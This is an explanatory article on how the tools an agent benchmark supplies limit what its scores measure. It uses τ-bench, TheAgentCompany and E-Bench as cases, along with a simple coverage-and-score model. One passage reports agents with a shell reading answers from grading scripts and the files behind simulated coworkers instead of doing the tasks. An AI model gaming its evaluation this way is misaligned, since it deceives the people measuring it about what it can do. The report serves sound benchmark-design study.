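# Hand-crafted tool environments in AI agent evaluation: how the tools supplied limit what a benchmark measures

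## How an agent benchmark supplies tools

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until the task ends or it stops. Researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks in fields like programming, office work and customer service. To act, an agent needs tools, which are functions it can call to read or change something outside the model, such as a database search or a command that edits a file. Many benchmarks supply a fixed set of tools that experts chose and wrote before the test and that the agent is not meant to extend. These tools, the data they act on and the rules that determine their responses make up a hand-crafted tool environment. An agent's score in that environment depends on both its skill and what the tools allow.

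A hypothetical customer service benchmark gives the agent four tools, which search a shop's orders, read an order in full, issue a refund and message the customer. In one task, a customer who has just moved house asks for a new delivery address on an order that has not shipped. No model could change the address with those four tools, so the agent apologizes to the customer. The grader, a short program that compares the shop's database with the result the designers wanted, records a zero. In another task, a customer wants her money back for a broken kettle and the agent refunds the wrong order. The grader records a zero again, although a better model would have refunded the right one. Somebody who sees only the total, say 60 tasks out of 100, cannot tell how many of the 40 failures were caused by missing tools and how many by the model's mistakes.

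*The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes developers who run a standard benchmark, see the composite score change by a few points, and cannot explain why.

### From request to grade

In a correct run of the kettle task, a program around the model, called the harness, first assembles the text the model will read: general instructions, the shop's refund policy, descriptions of the four tools and the customer's complaint. The model replies with text proposing a search of the orders for the customer's email address. The harness checks that the tool exists and that the inputs have the right form, then runs the function, which returns two orders. It adds them to the history and calls the model again. The model proposes reading the second order, which shows a kettle at 40 dollars. It then proposes a 40-dollar refund, which changes the database when the harness runs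 it. After the model writes to the customer and stops, the grader runs.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, describe the loop formally. At step $t$, the environment is in state $e_t$, and the harness builds a context $c_t$ from the goal and the observations so far. The model $M$ produces a proposal $y_t \sim M(\cdot \mid c_t)$. If the harness approves the proposal, it turns it into an executable action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a new state $e_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid e_t, a_t)$, where $T$ is the rule for how the environment responds.

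A missing tool shows up as a difference between the model's proposal $y_t$ and the action $a_t$. A model can write a call to a change-address function that nobody supplied, but that call never becomes an action. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) puts runs that end this way in a separate category, "invalid action", and attributes most of them to poor instruction following. That explanation is often right, but in the address task an invalid call might be a reasonable thing to try.

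*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) separates two uses of the word "harness". An evaluation harness runs the tasks and collects the grades, while an agent harness acts during the task. On its own, the word now usually means the agent harness, which many papers call a scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* adds that testing "an agent" always means testing the harness and the model together. It also distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, the final state of the environment. For example, an agent's statement that it has booked a flight is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

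### What the designers fix

The designers of the invented shop write the tools and give the model a description of what each one does. They also fill the database, decide what the agent may do (perhaps issue refunds of up to 100 dollars) and write the grader.

τ-bench (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a real benchmark close to this one, with simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The retail half has 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks. Its agent gets a written policy and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. The tools' code enforces some of the policy's rules, for example by returning an error if a payment method isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply other rules itself, such as the airline's baggage allowances. Yao and colleagues designed the database structure, tools and policies by hand and kept them as simple as they could. GPT-4 then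 wrote code to generate the data, and people wrote and checked the tasks. The reward is $r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$, where the first factor is 1 only if the final database exactly matches the intended one, and the second is 1 only if the agent told the customer every required fact. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can earn the full reward while breaking the policy, for instance by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

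Designers check that a task is possible by writing a reference solution that passes the grader. Anthropic recommends writing one for every task, and says that a task strong models fail in every one of many runs is more often broken than hard. In τ-bench, the hidden answer to each task is a list of calls to the supplied tools that change the database to the correct end state. Yao and colleagues also ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected those with low or zero success.

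Such a check would have revealed the problem with the address task, but only if the designers had to solve it with the agent's four tools. If a designer had typed the new address directly into the answer database, the task would have looked solvable even though the agent could not complete it. When a person solves a task with a web browser or full access to the machine, this proves that the task has an answer, but not that the agent can reach it with its own tools.

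A reference solution also shows only one way to solve a task, and a grader may reject others. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher there found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results could not be reproduced exactly because they depended on chance. After Anthropic fixed the faults and switched to a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Because Anthropic made both changes between the two scores, the scores do not show how much of the gain came from the harness.

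### Ways of acting

In the invented shop, the agent acts through typed tools, a fixed list of named functions with declared inputs. For example, the refund function takes only an order number and an amount.

Designers can also put such functions on a separate server. The Model Context Protocol (2024), or MCP, is an open standard that gives servers a common format for offering tools, data and ready-made prompts to AI applications. Moving the shop's four tools onto an MCP server still would not let the agent change an address, but the protocol did let benchmark builders use servers that already existed. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) has 1,000 tasks over 36 real servers with 220 tools. Each task includes plausible tools that the agent does not need, to test whether it finds the right ones.

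Some agents work through a graphical interface instead, using screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. What they can do depends more on the application than on the designers' tool list. If an online shop's order page has an address field, the agent can change the address even though nobody wrote a function for it.

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) studies two further arrangements. In the first, programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short program that can affect the outside world only through a fixed list of typed tools. The shop's agent could refund thirty customers in one loop but still could not edit an address. The second gives the agent a shell, a command line on which it can run arbitrary programs. Many papers call this "bash", after a common shell. With a shell and the right password, the agent could change the address directly in the database.

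The designers of a shell environment still decide which programs, passwords and network connections the agent gets. While Mak and colleagues were preparing TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software firm, agents with a shell extracted answers from the grading scripts in its public code repository, or read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of talking to them. The team blocked access to the repository and encrypted the files.

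### Environment or harness

Researchers disagree about whether tools are part of the harness. Zhang and colleagues place the environment and the success criteria outside the harness, and when they compare harnesses, they treat tool access as an outside condition to hold equal. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts everything except the model as harness, including tools, MCP servers and the machine on which the agent works. *MedicalHarness* (2026) holds the task environments fixed but lets each harness supply its own tool descriptions and formats.

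Whether tools count as part of the environment or the harness affects how a change in score is interpreted. Suppose a second team runs the shop benchmark with a harness that includes an address-changing tool, and the score rises from 60 to 70. The team has built a better agent if tools belong to the harness, but has taken a different test if they belong to the environment. Published scores can be ambiguous in the same way. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a coding benchmark, Claw-SWE-Bench, in which the choice of harness shifts scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4, with prompt, budget, workspace and grader all fixed. Harnesses often bring their own tools, so tools may account for some of the 27.4 points, but the figure alone does not show how many. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the dispute by treating a score as a property of the whole configuration of model, harness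 and environment, but this does not separate the effect of each part. To work out how tools affect a score, it is easier to count them as part of the environment and use "harness" only for the program that runs them.

### From API collections to the command line

The first tool benchmarks, in 2023, began with the tools and derived the tasks from them. *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, April 2023) describes a benchmark with 73 APIs (application programming interfaces, functions that one program offers to another), which engineers spent 98 person-days writing. Annotators then received a random sample of these tools and imagined a request that the sample could resolve. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, July 2023) introduced ToolBench, which uses 16,464 APIs collected from an online marketplace. ChatGPT invented requests for sampled combinations of them. When tasks are derived from the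 tools, the tools should nearly always suffice. Qin and colleagues still gave the model a function named "Finish by Giving Up" for cases in which the APIs could not do the job.

A benchmark with high coverage can also lose some of it over time. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *ToLeaP*, tried to reproduce 33 tool benchmarks and found that updates to the online services behind ToolBench had broken its connections. They traced at least 10% of the failures they examined to wrong information in the benchmarks.

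AgentBench followed in August 2023. Liu and colleagues tested 27 models in eight environments, including a Linux shell, an SQL database, a web shop and a card game. Three months later, *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) instead prescribed no tools. It contains 466 questions with short, checkable answers, and many of the questions require searching the web or working with an attached file. Mialon and colleagues worried that closed environments measure how well an assistant has learned particular APIs. People answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%.

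When a benchmark doesn't specify the tools, whoever runs the test chooses them. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran GAIA with 14 models and two harnesses, so its results table has to list the model and the harness for every score.

In June 2024, τ-bench returned to hand-built typed tools and added a simulated customer to the conversation. Its successor, τ²-bench, lets the customer call tools too, as in a technical-support call, and adds 114 telecom tasks, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). *TerminalWorld* (2026) traces a parallel line of command-line tests from NL2Bash (2018), which covered the translation of plain language into single commands, to Terminal-Bench (2025), which gives the agent a whole working machine. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes Terminal-Bench's 89 hand-crafted tasks, each with a written instruction, a self-contained computing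 environment, a set of tests and a reference solution. The agent acts only by issuing shell commands. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) notes that in version 2.1 the agent does not see the tests.

All of these designs remain in use in 2026. For *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) had experts pick out good "skills", folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load, and then write 30 tasks around them. Mak and colleagues started with existing tasks. TheAgentCompany had no typed tools for a model to call, so they wrote 60 to cover its 174 tasks.

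A benchmark's tools can also change while its name stays the same. APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and law, ran on nine MCP servers in June 2026 and on eleven by mid-July. Mak and colleagues kept the June version to avoid paid data services. They warn against comparing their scores directly with those on the public leaderboard, which uses the newer servers and a higher reasoning setting.

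More researchers now report the harness next to the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues for this by citing Claude Opus 4.5's scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, which are 45.9% with a standardized harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. *InfoOrgBench* (November 2026) reports results for all 45 combinations of nine models and five harnesses. One harness offers only a handful of typed tools for looking through the records, moving them and checking the inventory. The other four are public products with their own tools, built-in instructions and ways of managing history, so a score gap between two harnesses on the same model reflects all of these differences.

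## Having an ability and having the means to use it

A benchmark score records what an agent did in one environment, but people usually cite it as evidence of what the agent can do. "Can" is ambiguous here. A pianist in a room without a piano can play Chopin in the sense that she has learned how, but in another sense she can't, because she has no instrument. Similarly, the shop agent that fails to change a delivery address may have the ability but lack the necessary tool, or it may lack the ability itself.

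### General and specific ability

Philosophers say that the pianist keeps her general ability to play but lacks the specific ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) gives the example of a trained tennis player, who has the specific ability to serve when she is at the service line with a racquet and ball, but only the general ability when she is miles from any court without a racquet. The entry also describes the philosopher Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between narrow abilities, which depend only on a person's internal makeup, and wide abilities, which also depend on the surroundings. By analogy, two copies of one model have the same narrow abilities even if one has the shop's four tools and the other also has a fifth that changes addresses.

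Having a specific ability takes more than having the right tools. In the sense Jaster (2020) uses in *Agents' Abilities*, a singer who is nervous enough to freeze lacks the specific ability to sing. An agent might likewise have every tool it needs and still fail at something it can generally do, perhaps because the history of earlier calls has grown too long for it to use well. Jaster also notes that abilities come in degrees, which depend on how good a performance is and how reliably the person can deliver it. Pass-or-fail benchmarks mostly measure reliability, but they can't measure even that on the address task, because the missing tool keeps every model's success rate at zero.

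*On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle, 2022) separates two meanings of "general". A person may have an ability even when she has no opportunity to use it, or she may be able to use it in many kinds of circumstances. In Kittle's example, four people can memorize a shuffled pack of cards, but only to music. Marvin needs one particular song, Mary needs heavy metal, Marty needs classical music, and Margot can use any music at all. All four keep their abilities in a silent room, but Margot's is much broader than Marvin's. A benchmark with one set of tools is like a contest that plays only Marvin's song. Marvin and Margot would tie, and nobody would learn that he fails with every other song. Two models with equal scores in the invented shop could likewise differ in a shop that arranges its tools differently.

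Skill at agent tasks involves using tools, just as skill at tennis involves using a racquet. A benchmark can define skill as how reliably an agent would succeed at a kind of task across a stated range of tool environments that allow success, and opportunity as whether the environment the agent actually gets allows success. The range has to be part of the definition of skill, because "customer service with any reasonable set of shop tools" and "customer service with these four functions" are different skills.

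### When a model has a capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt an old philosophical analysis, according to which a person has an ability if she would succeed if she tried. Let $\varphi$ be an action, such as adding two numbers, and let $c$ be the chosen way of testing it, which fixes the questions and what counts as success. A model $M$ is able to $\varphi_c$ if and only if there is some set of background conditions $B$ in which this conditional holds reliably across the questions:

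$$\text{aiming at } \varphi_c \text{ best explains } M\text{'s output} \;\Rightarrow\; M \text{ succeeds at } \varphi_c$$

The left-hand side takes the place of "trying", and Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioral test for it. The output should change when the question changes in a way that matters, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. A model that is adding 23 and 34 should give a new answer if 23 becomes 24, but not if the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will get 23 + 34 right, but will still output 57 when 23 becomes 24. An evaluator should discard the correct answer, because it isn't evidence that the model can add.

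Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and parameters, the numbers it learned in training. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the prompt, the documentation for plug-ins and any external program that runs the model's code. By this division, tools are background conditions too. The definition requires success in only *some* set of conditions, so a model that reliably changes addresses with a fifth tool is able to change addresses even when the shop supplies only four. A benchmark with fixed tools tests only one set of conditions. Reliable success there can establish the ability, but failure does not rule it out, because the model might succeed under other conditions.

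Other evaluation researchers also use this definition, for example in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025). The definition relies on a distinction that cognitive scientists draw between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example similar to a missing tool. A false-belief test checks whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken. A base model, which has learned only to continue text, may be unable to answer the test in the required format, but the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may show that it has the competence.

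### Capabilities and affordances

Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behavior, made a similar distinction for regulators in 2023. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues use "affordances" to mean the resources and opportunities that let a system affect the world, such as internet access. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it could obtain from its present position. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers but could find a calculator if it had a web browser, which makes the addition reachable.

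Changing an address is outside the shop agent's contextual capabilities, whatever model it runs on. If one of its tools let it ask a manager for more access, and the manager would agree, it could change the address. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a system may be capable of corresponding with people but cannot do so without access to an email service.

The two accounts draw the boundary of the agent in different places. Sharkey and colleagues count the standing prompts as part of the AI system, because a model can learn new skills from reading them, while Harding and Sharadin do not. A tool consists of a function and a description that the model reads. Both accounts place the function in the agent's surroundings, but for Sharkey and colleagues the description can change the system itself. In *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of experiments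 on tools and reusable skills, Zhang (2026) notes that names and descriptions in the prompt can alter an agent's behavior even if it never calls the tool. A researcher who adds a tool therefore usually changes what the model reads as well as what it can do.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a model that works well on a command line takes the shop test with only the four typed tools. The shell is part of the model's surroundings, and the model keeps its skill without one, as a pianist does without a piano. Harding and Sharadin offer a rule for such questions: if something around a model stays the same in every evaluation of it, it makes sense to treat that thing as part of the model. The shop's tools are the same for every model that takes the shop test, but each model is given other tools in other tests, so the shop's tools don't count as part of the model. But if a product always ships with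 the same tools, someone who only evaluates that product can reasonably count them as part of the agent. People sometimes treat equipment this way too. Kittle quotes a husband who tells a doctor that his wife, whose hands are nearly useless, wrote a note on a special computer. Kittle takes him to be crediting her with a standing ability to write, although she needs the device.

If the shop agent can program well enough to write the missing address-changing function but isn't allowed to, the meaning of its zero on the address task depends on how the designers stop it. They may give it no way to run code. Harding and Sharadin discuss a comparable barrier, an imaginary content filter that catches every harmful output before a user sees it, and conclude that the model keeps its general ability but lacks the ability in that deployment. The designers might instead supply a shell with the right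 access and forbid new tools only in the instructions. The agent then has the means to change the address, and whether it uses them depends on its propensity, Sharkey and colleagues' term for a system's tendency toward one behavior over another. An obedient agent gets a zero, while a disobedient one passes. Under Harding and Sharadin's analysis, the obedient run isn't an attempt to change the address, so an evaluator should discard it rather than count it as a failure.

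**An agent whose single tool does the whole task.** A fifth function in the shop might take an order number, read the complaint, apply the policy and fix whatever is wrong. Nearly any model would then score close to 100. The definition of capability now looks too generous, since even a weak model succeeds under these conditions. Harding and Sharadin respond to rigged conditions by counting only real attempts. That rules out a model that calls the function with the same order number every time, because its output doesn't change with the question, but it still counts a model that finds the right order number in the message and passes it on. This second model has shown that it can find order numbers, but the credit for settling the complaints belongs to the tool, which is part of the environment.

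Something close to this happened in a real benchmark. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports an audit by the benchmark's own makers, who found that the harness, not the model, was carrying out the decisive steps. The resulting payloads were byte-identical in all 21 pairs of models, so every model tied. The models still tied when the makers replaced only the scoring method. When they instead kept the old scorer and gave the decisions back to the models, differences appeared but were graded wrongly. The benchmark gave a usable measurement only with both repairs.

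*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) lists tool use as a separate capability, which includes knowing what different tools can and cannot do and picking the best one for each part of a job. In a benchmark meant to measure this capability, the tool list is part of the test, and the unneeded tools in MCP-Atlas work like the wrong answers in a multiple-choice question. The tools are still part of the agent's environment, but choosing among them is up to the agent unless the harness chooses first. Zhang distinguishes the tools an agent can see, those a search program ranks highly, those that are loaded or run, how the agent uses them, and the final outcome. If a search program in the harness never shortlists the right tool, the agent can fail without having chosen badly.

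Even a missing tool can test this skill. When none of the four functions can change an address, an agent that understands its tools should notice and tell the customer. The grader gave the shop agent's apology a zero, though it may have been the best available response.

### What a missing tool does to validity

In psychological testing, a construct is what a test is meant to measure, and a test has construct validity to the extent that it measures its construct. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies this idea to agents and treats content validity as one part of construct validity. A test has content validity to the extent that it covers the full scope of the construct, not only what is easy to measure.

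The psychologist Samuel Messick described two main ways a test can fall short. It can leave out part of what it is meant to measure, which he called construct underrepresentation, or its scores can depend on something else, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. A history exam written in needlessly difficult prose has the second fault because it partly measures reading ability.

A missing tool can cause either fault, depending on how the designers respond. If they delete the address-change task because the agent has no tool for it, the remaining tasks are fair, but the benchmark underrepresents customer service because it no longer covers a common request. If they leave the task in, the score depends partly on the toolset, which is irrelevant to the agent's skill. A task that no agent can pass lowers all scores equally, so it creates no variance between agents. Variance appears when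 some agents find a workaround, or when people compare scores from two versions of the benchmark with different tools.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct criterion for agents. Its Agentic Benchmark Checklist separates outcome validity, where a passing grade truly indicates success at the task, from task validity, where a task is solvable "if and only if the agent possesses the target capability". The address task fails the "if" half, since an agent with the capability may still be unable to solve it. A tool that does the whole task violates the "only if" half. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) concentrate on that half in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* and hold that a score supports a claim about a capability only while success still requires that capability.

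Zhu and colleagues found problems with task validity in seven of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, including τ-bench. Some τ-bench requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct response is to leave the database unchanged, so an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and outscored an agent built on GPT-4o. Impossible tasks can therefore raise an agent's score as well as lower it.

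Three items on the checklist deal directly with tools: stating the versions of installed tools, keeping online services available within their usage limits, and stopping the test if a service fails. They guard against broken tools but not missing ones. The closest safeguards against missing tools are running an automatic solver, if it is limited to the agent's tools, and examining easy tasks that agents consistently fail.

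### The argument in four steps

The case against reading such scores as measures of skill can be put as a short argument:

1. An agent's score depends on the tools it gets as well as on its skill.
2. The toolsets that experts write are incomplete for the work they stand for.
3. One score with one toolset cannot separate the effect of the tools from the effect of skill.
4. So the score is not a measure of skill alone.

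Premise 1 is trivial in its weak form, since an agent without tools would score zero in the shop. It is interesting if realistic changes to a toolset shift scores by amounts that people would otherwise attribute to the model. Only experiments can show whether this happens.

Premise 2 is about the work as a whole, not just the tasks a benchmark lists. The 60 typed tools that Mak and colleagues wrote for TheAgentCompany may well be enough for its 174 tasks, but a real software firm has far more to do. Designers who derive tasks from tools can make premise 2 false for their own task list, but the premise applies again if they describe the score as a measure of customer service in general.

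Premise 3 is a point about arithmetic. A score of 60 out of 100 fits an excellent agent whose tools allow only 60 of the tasks, and also a mediocre agent whose tools allow all of them. In Zhang's notation, $\mu_a(x)$ is the average result on task $x$ over many runs with configuration $a$, which might be a model with four tools. The effect of switching from configuration $a'$ to $a$ is

$$\tau_{a,a'} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mu_a(x) - \mu_{a'}(x)\right],$$

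the average difference over all the tasks. A benchmark with one toolset supplies the first term and nothing to subtract from it. Comparing the tasks on which an agent used some tool with those on which it didn't is no substitute. The agent itself sorted the tasks into those groups, and one group may simply be harder. Other evidence, such as transcripts, can help, but premise 3 concerns the score by itself.

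The conclusion is compatible with the score being informative about skill, and with the better of two models coming first. Premises 1 and 3 are enough to reach it. Premise 2, that the tools exclude some of the work, makes it matter in practice.

A shop owner could accept all four steps and still want to test the agent with the limited toolset. She plans to run an agent with exactly these four tools and wants to know how many of her customers' problems it will solve. The missing address function will affect her customers, so she wants it to affect the score. She would learn less from a test that gave the agent a shell. Harding and Sharadin allow for her question by describing abilities that are specific to a deployment, and a fair test of these holds fixed whatever the deployment holds fixed. They also use the term ecological validity for the similarity between a test and the setting in which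 people will use the model, and a complete toolset could make a test worse by that standard.

The objection succeeds for her purposes, but only while the benchmark's tools match hers, and it changes what is being measured from an agent's skill to the performance of a whole system. Most people who read a published score have other tools, or want to compare models for jobs they haven't specified yet. *Just aware enough* (2026) distinguishes evaluating performance on a task from evaluating an ability, and holds that information about abilities matters for predicting behavior outside narrowly controlled conditions. A safety evaluator needs to make such predictions, because users may later connect a model to tools that the test didn't include.

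Even the shop owner will need to know whether the model lacks skill or a tool once she wants a better result, because she will have to choose between paying for a more expensive model and asking a programmer to spend an afternoon writing one more function.

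## What tool coverage is and how it enters a score

A new function raises the shop agent's score more if more tasks need it. Tool coverage is the share of a stated set of tasks for which the supplied tools offer a direct route to success, so it depends on the tasks as well as the tools. If a designer draws 100 tasks at random from the shop's inbox, the four tools might offer a direct route for 60 of them, a coverage of 60%. If she instead writes 100 tasks about refunds, the same four tools have a coverage of 100%.

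### Three groups of tasks

Every task falls into one of three groups. Some tasks, such as the refund for the broken kettle, have a direct route that the designers provided. Others have only a workaround that the designers did not provide for. For example, a customer who bought a toaster the day before a sale might ask for the sale price. The shop has no function for changing a price, but the agent can refund the difference. The remaining tasks, like the address change, are unreachable.

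The grader also affects how a task is classified. If it compares the customer's net payment with the sale price, the partial refund passes. If it requires a new price in the order record, the refund fails and the task is unreachable.

It is not always easy to tell a direct route from a workaround. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) has 323 tasks set in simulated versions of three Tencent products: a game, a music service and a meeting planner. A model wrote the tasks using code and SQL, a database query language, but the agent gets neither in the basic version of the test. If a request concerns all the unavailable songs among a user's favorites, a single query can find them, but the agent has to go through the favorites with its ordinary tools. The 11 models tested averaged about 60 tool calls per task. Zheng and colleagues meant agents to combine tools, so in one sense they provided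 the route, but their procedure did not require anyone to work out the combination beforehand.

In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) added 158 typed tools to a desktop benchmark in which agents otherwise click and type, and sorted its 361 tasks by hand. In 250 of them (69%), at least one tool made the work substantially more efficient. This criterion is looser than coverage, because a tool can speed up a task without completing it. The other 111 tasks remain within reach because the agent still has the mouse and keyboard.

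### From coverage to a score

Let $d$ be the share of tasks with a direct route, which is the coverage, and $r$ the share that an agent can reach only by a workaround. The remaining share, $1 - d - r$, is unreachable. If an agent succeeds at a rate $p$ on the tasks with a direct route and at a rate $w$ on those that need a workaround, its score is

$$S = d\,p + r\,w.$$

The ceiling, the highest score any agent could get with these tools, is $d + r$. This is an illustrative model made for this reference, and the three examples that follow use invented numbers.

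The formula assumes that no agent passes an unreachable task, but a faulty grader can mark one as passed. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them.

An agent can also succeed by luck when a tool is missing. Suppose the shop lacked its function for reading an order in full. A search would return two order numbers, and an agent that had learned the kettle's price from the customer would still have to guess which order to refund. However skilled it was, it would be right half the time. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (Anand, Wang and Du, 2026) calculates a limit of this kind exactly. In one of its tests, a program makes eight choices in a row, and each correct choice depends on values that change at random after every step. A program that sees the values only at the start has to guess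 seven times. With four options per choice, its chance of finishing is at most $4^{-7}$, or about 1 in 16,000. A program with perfect memory never finished under these conditions, but it always finished when it could see the new values after every step. A missing tool for reading information can therefore lower the ceiling almost as much as a missing tool for acting.

**Example (a): unreachable tasks.** Let $d = 0.6$ and $r = 0$, so that 40% of the tasks are unreachable. An agent with $p = 0.9$ scores 54%, and one with $p = 0.7$ scores 42%. If the tools covered every task and both agents kept their success rates, they would score 90% and 70%. The missing tools shrink the gap from 20 points to 12, but the order stays the same because both scores are multiplied by 0.6.

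The smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. Both agents always fail the unreachable tasks, so a benchmark with 100 tasks separates them no better than one with only the 60 reachable tasks. Anyone who knows the ceiling can divide the score by it to get the agent's success rate on reachable tasks. For example, a score of 54 with a ceiling of 60 gives a success rate of 90%.

In example (b), Agent A is reliable with the supplied tools but never finds a workaround ($p = 0.9$, $w = 0$). Agent B makes more mistakes on ordinary tasks but finds a workaround half the time ($p = 0.7$, $w = 0.5$).

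| Tool environment | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| $d = 0.9$, $r = 0.1$ | 81% | 68% |
| $d = 0.5$, $r = 0.5$ | 45% | 60% |

B's 68% is made up of 63 points from direct routes and 5 from workarounds, while its 60% is made up of 35 and 25. In general, A leads as long as

$$d\,(p_A - p_B) > r\,(w_B - w_A),$$

which here means $0.2d > 0.5r$. If every task is reachable in one way or the other, B overtakes A once coverage falls below five sevenths, or about 71%.

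The ceiling is 100% in both rows of the table, so checking only that every task is possible would not reveal that the ranking depends on the tools. Real rankings can also change with the tools. On E-Bench, Kimi-K3 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 73.8% to 68.8% with ordinary tools, but Claude Opus 4.8 leads by 81.1% to 77.6% when agents can also run code.

### Lowered scores and narrowed tasks

**Example (c): a shorter task list.** Another benchmark's tools also cover 60% of a job, but its designers keep only the tasks that the tools cover. An agent scores 90% on these tasks. Suppose the designers later complete the tools and test the whole job, and the agent does as well as before on the original tasks. Those tasks would contribute $0.6 \times 90 = 54$ percentage points to the new score. The missing tasks would add 0 to 40 points, depending on how many the agent completes. Its score on the whole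 job would therefore be between 54% and 94%.

The range is as wide as the share of the job that the designers left out, and adding more tasks of the same kinds would not narrow it. The ranking of agents is also uncertain, because a second agent that scored 80% on the short list would succeed at between 48% and 88% of the whole job and so might be better than the first. These ranges also assume that an agent's skill on the original tasks stays the same when it has more tools, which may be false if the extra tools make the right one harder to pick.

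In examples (a) and (c), the tools cover 60% of the work and the agent has $p = 0.9$, but it scores 54% in one and 90% in the other. The scores differ because one test includes the tasks its tools don't cover, which lowers the score, while the other leaves them out, which narrows the set of tasks.

When missing tools lower the score, every agent fails the same tasks, and somebody can look into why. A narrowed task set is harder to notice from the results because no agent ever attempts the missing tasks. The set can still have what *Measuring what Matters* (2025) calls face validity, meaning that the test looks right on its surface. In the shop benchmark, every remaining task would still be a believable customer request, although no customer would ever ask for a new address.

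If a task has a reference solution that uses only the agent's own tools, missing tools can't lower the score, but requiring such a solution can cause narrowing. When the shop's designers find that they can't solve the address task with the four tools, they can write a fifth tool, change the task or delete it. Only writing the fifth tool keeps address changes in the benchmark, and that is usually more work than deleting a task.

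Reference solutions made with stronger tools do not give the same guarantee. To check the tasks in E-Bench, Zheng and colleagues gave three models the SQL and code tools and kept a task if at least two of them reproduced the recorded changes to the database. This is evidence that the recorded answer is right, but not that an agent can reach it with ordinary tools. Kimi-K3 solved 87.6% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts without code, so at least that share can be solved that way. It is unknown whether the tasks that no agent has solved can be solved with ordinary tools.

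Deriving tasks from tools, as the first tool benchmarks did, narrows a benchmark even if no tasks are deleted. Jia and colleagues criticize a newer benchmark, MCP-Bench, for deriving its tasks this way, which they say leaves a gap between the tasks and open-ended real-world problems.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) maps the tasks in agent benchmarks onto one taxonomy of work domains and another of skills, and finds that together the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the domains and 85.4% of the skills. These figures give a rough idea of how much the benchmarks leave out. They can't replace the 60% in example (c), because they count categories rather than the amount of work in each, and missing tools are only one possible reason for a gap.

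### TAE-Bench

*Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, November 2026) introduced TAE-Bench, a benchmark whose tools cover its complete task list. Its 191 tasks involve documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code. In one kind of task, the agent audits expense claims by comparing the amounts in a spreadsheet with photographs of receipts and a written policy. Every model works through the same harness and has access to the same catalog of 27 tools, except that the two tools that reach the web are available only in tasks that need a network connection.

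Liu and colleagues say they ensure that these tools suffice for every task. They replayed a reference solution to each task, starting from the materials the agent receives, and required it to earn full credit from the grader. Three people also solved each task independently, producing 573 human solutions.

In the terms of the model, coverage is 100%, so the score equals $p$. GPT-6 Astra completed 166 of the 191 tasks, and missing tools do not explain its 25 failures. Other features of the environment, such as a tool that misreads a blurred receipt, might explain them.

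Coverage this high is easier to reach than it would be in the shop, because the 27 tools include a shell and a Python interpreter. If no tool performs a calculation, the agent can write a program that does. This also makes direct routes harder to distinguish from workarounds, since the designers supplied a general way to make new routes.

The tools may be enough for these 191 tasks but still not support much of the work in the fields the tasks come from, which include finance, engineering and law. The catalog has tools for reading files, web pages, pictures and recordings, but none for writing to a colleague or approving a payment in a company's accounts. An auditor who finds a suspicious receipt would normally ask the employee about it, which an agent with only these tools could not do.

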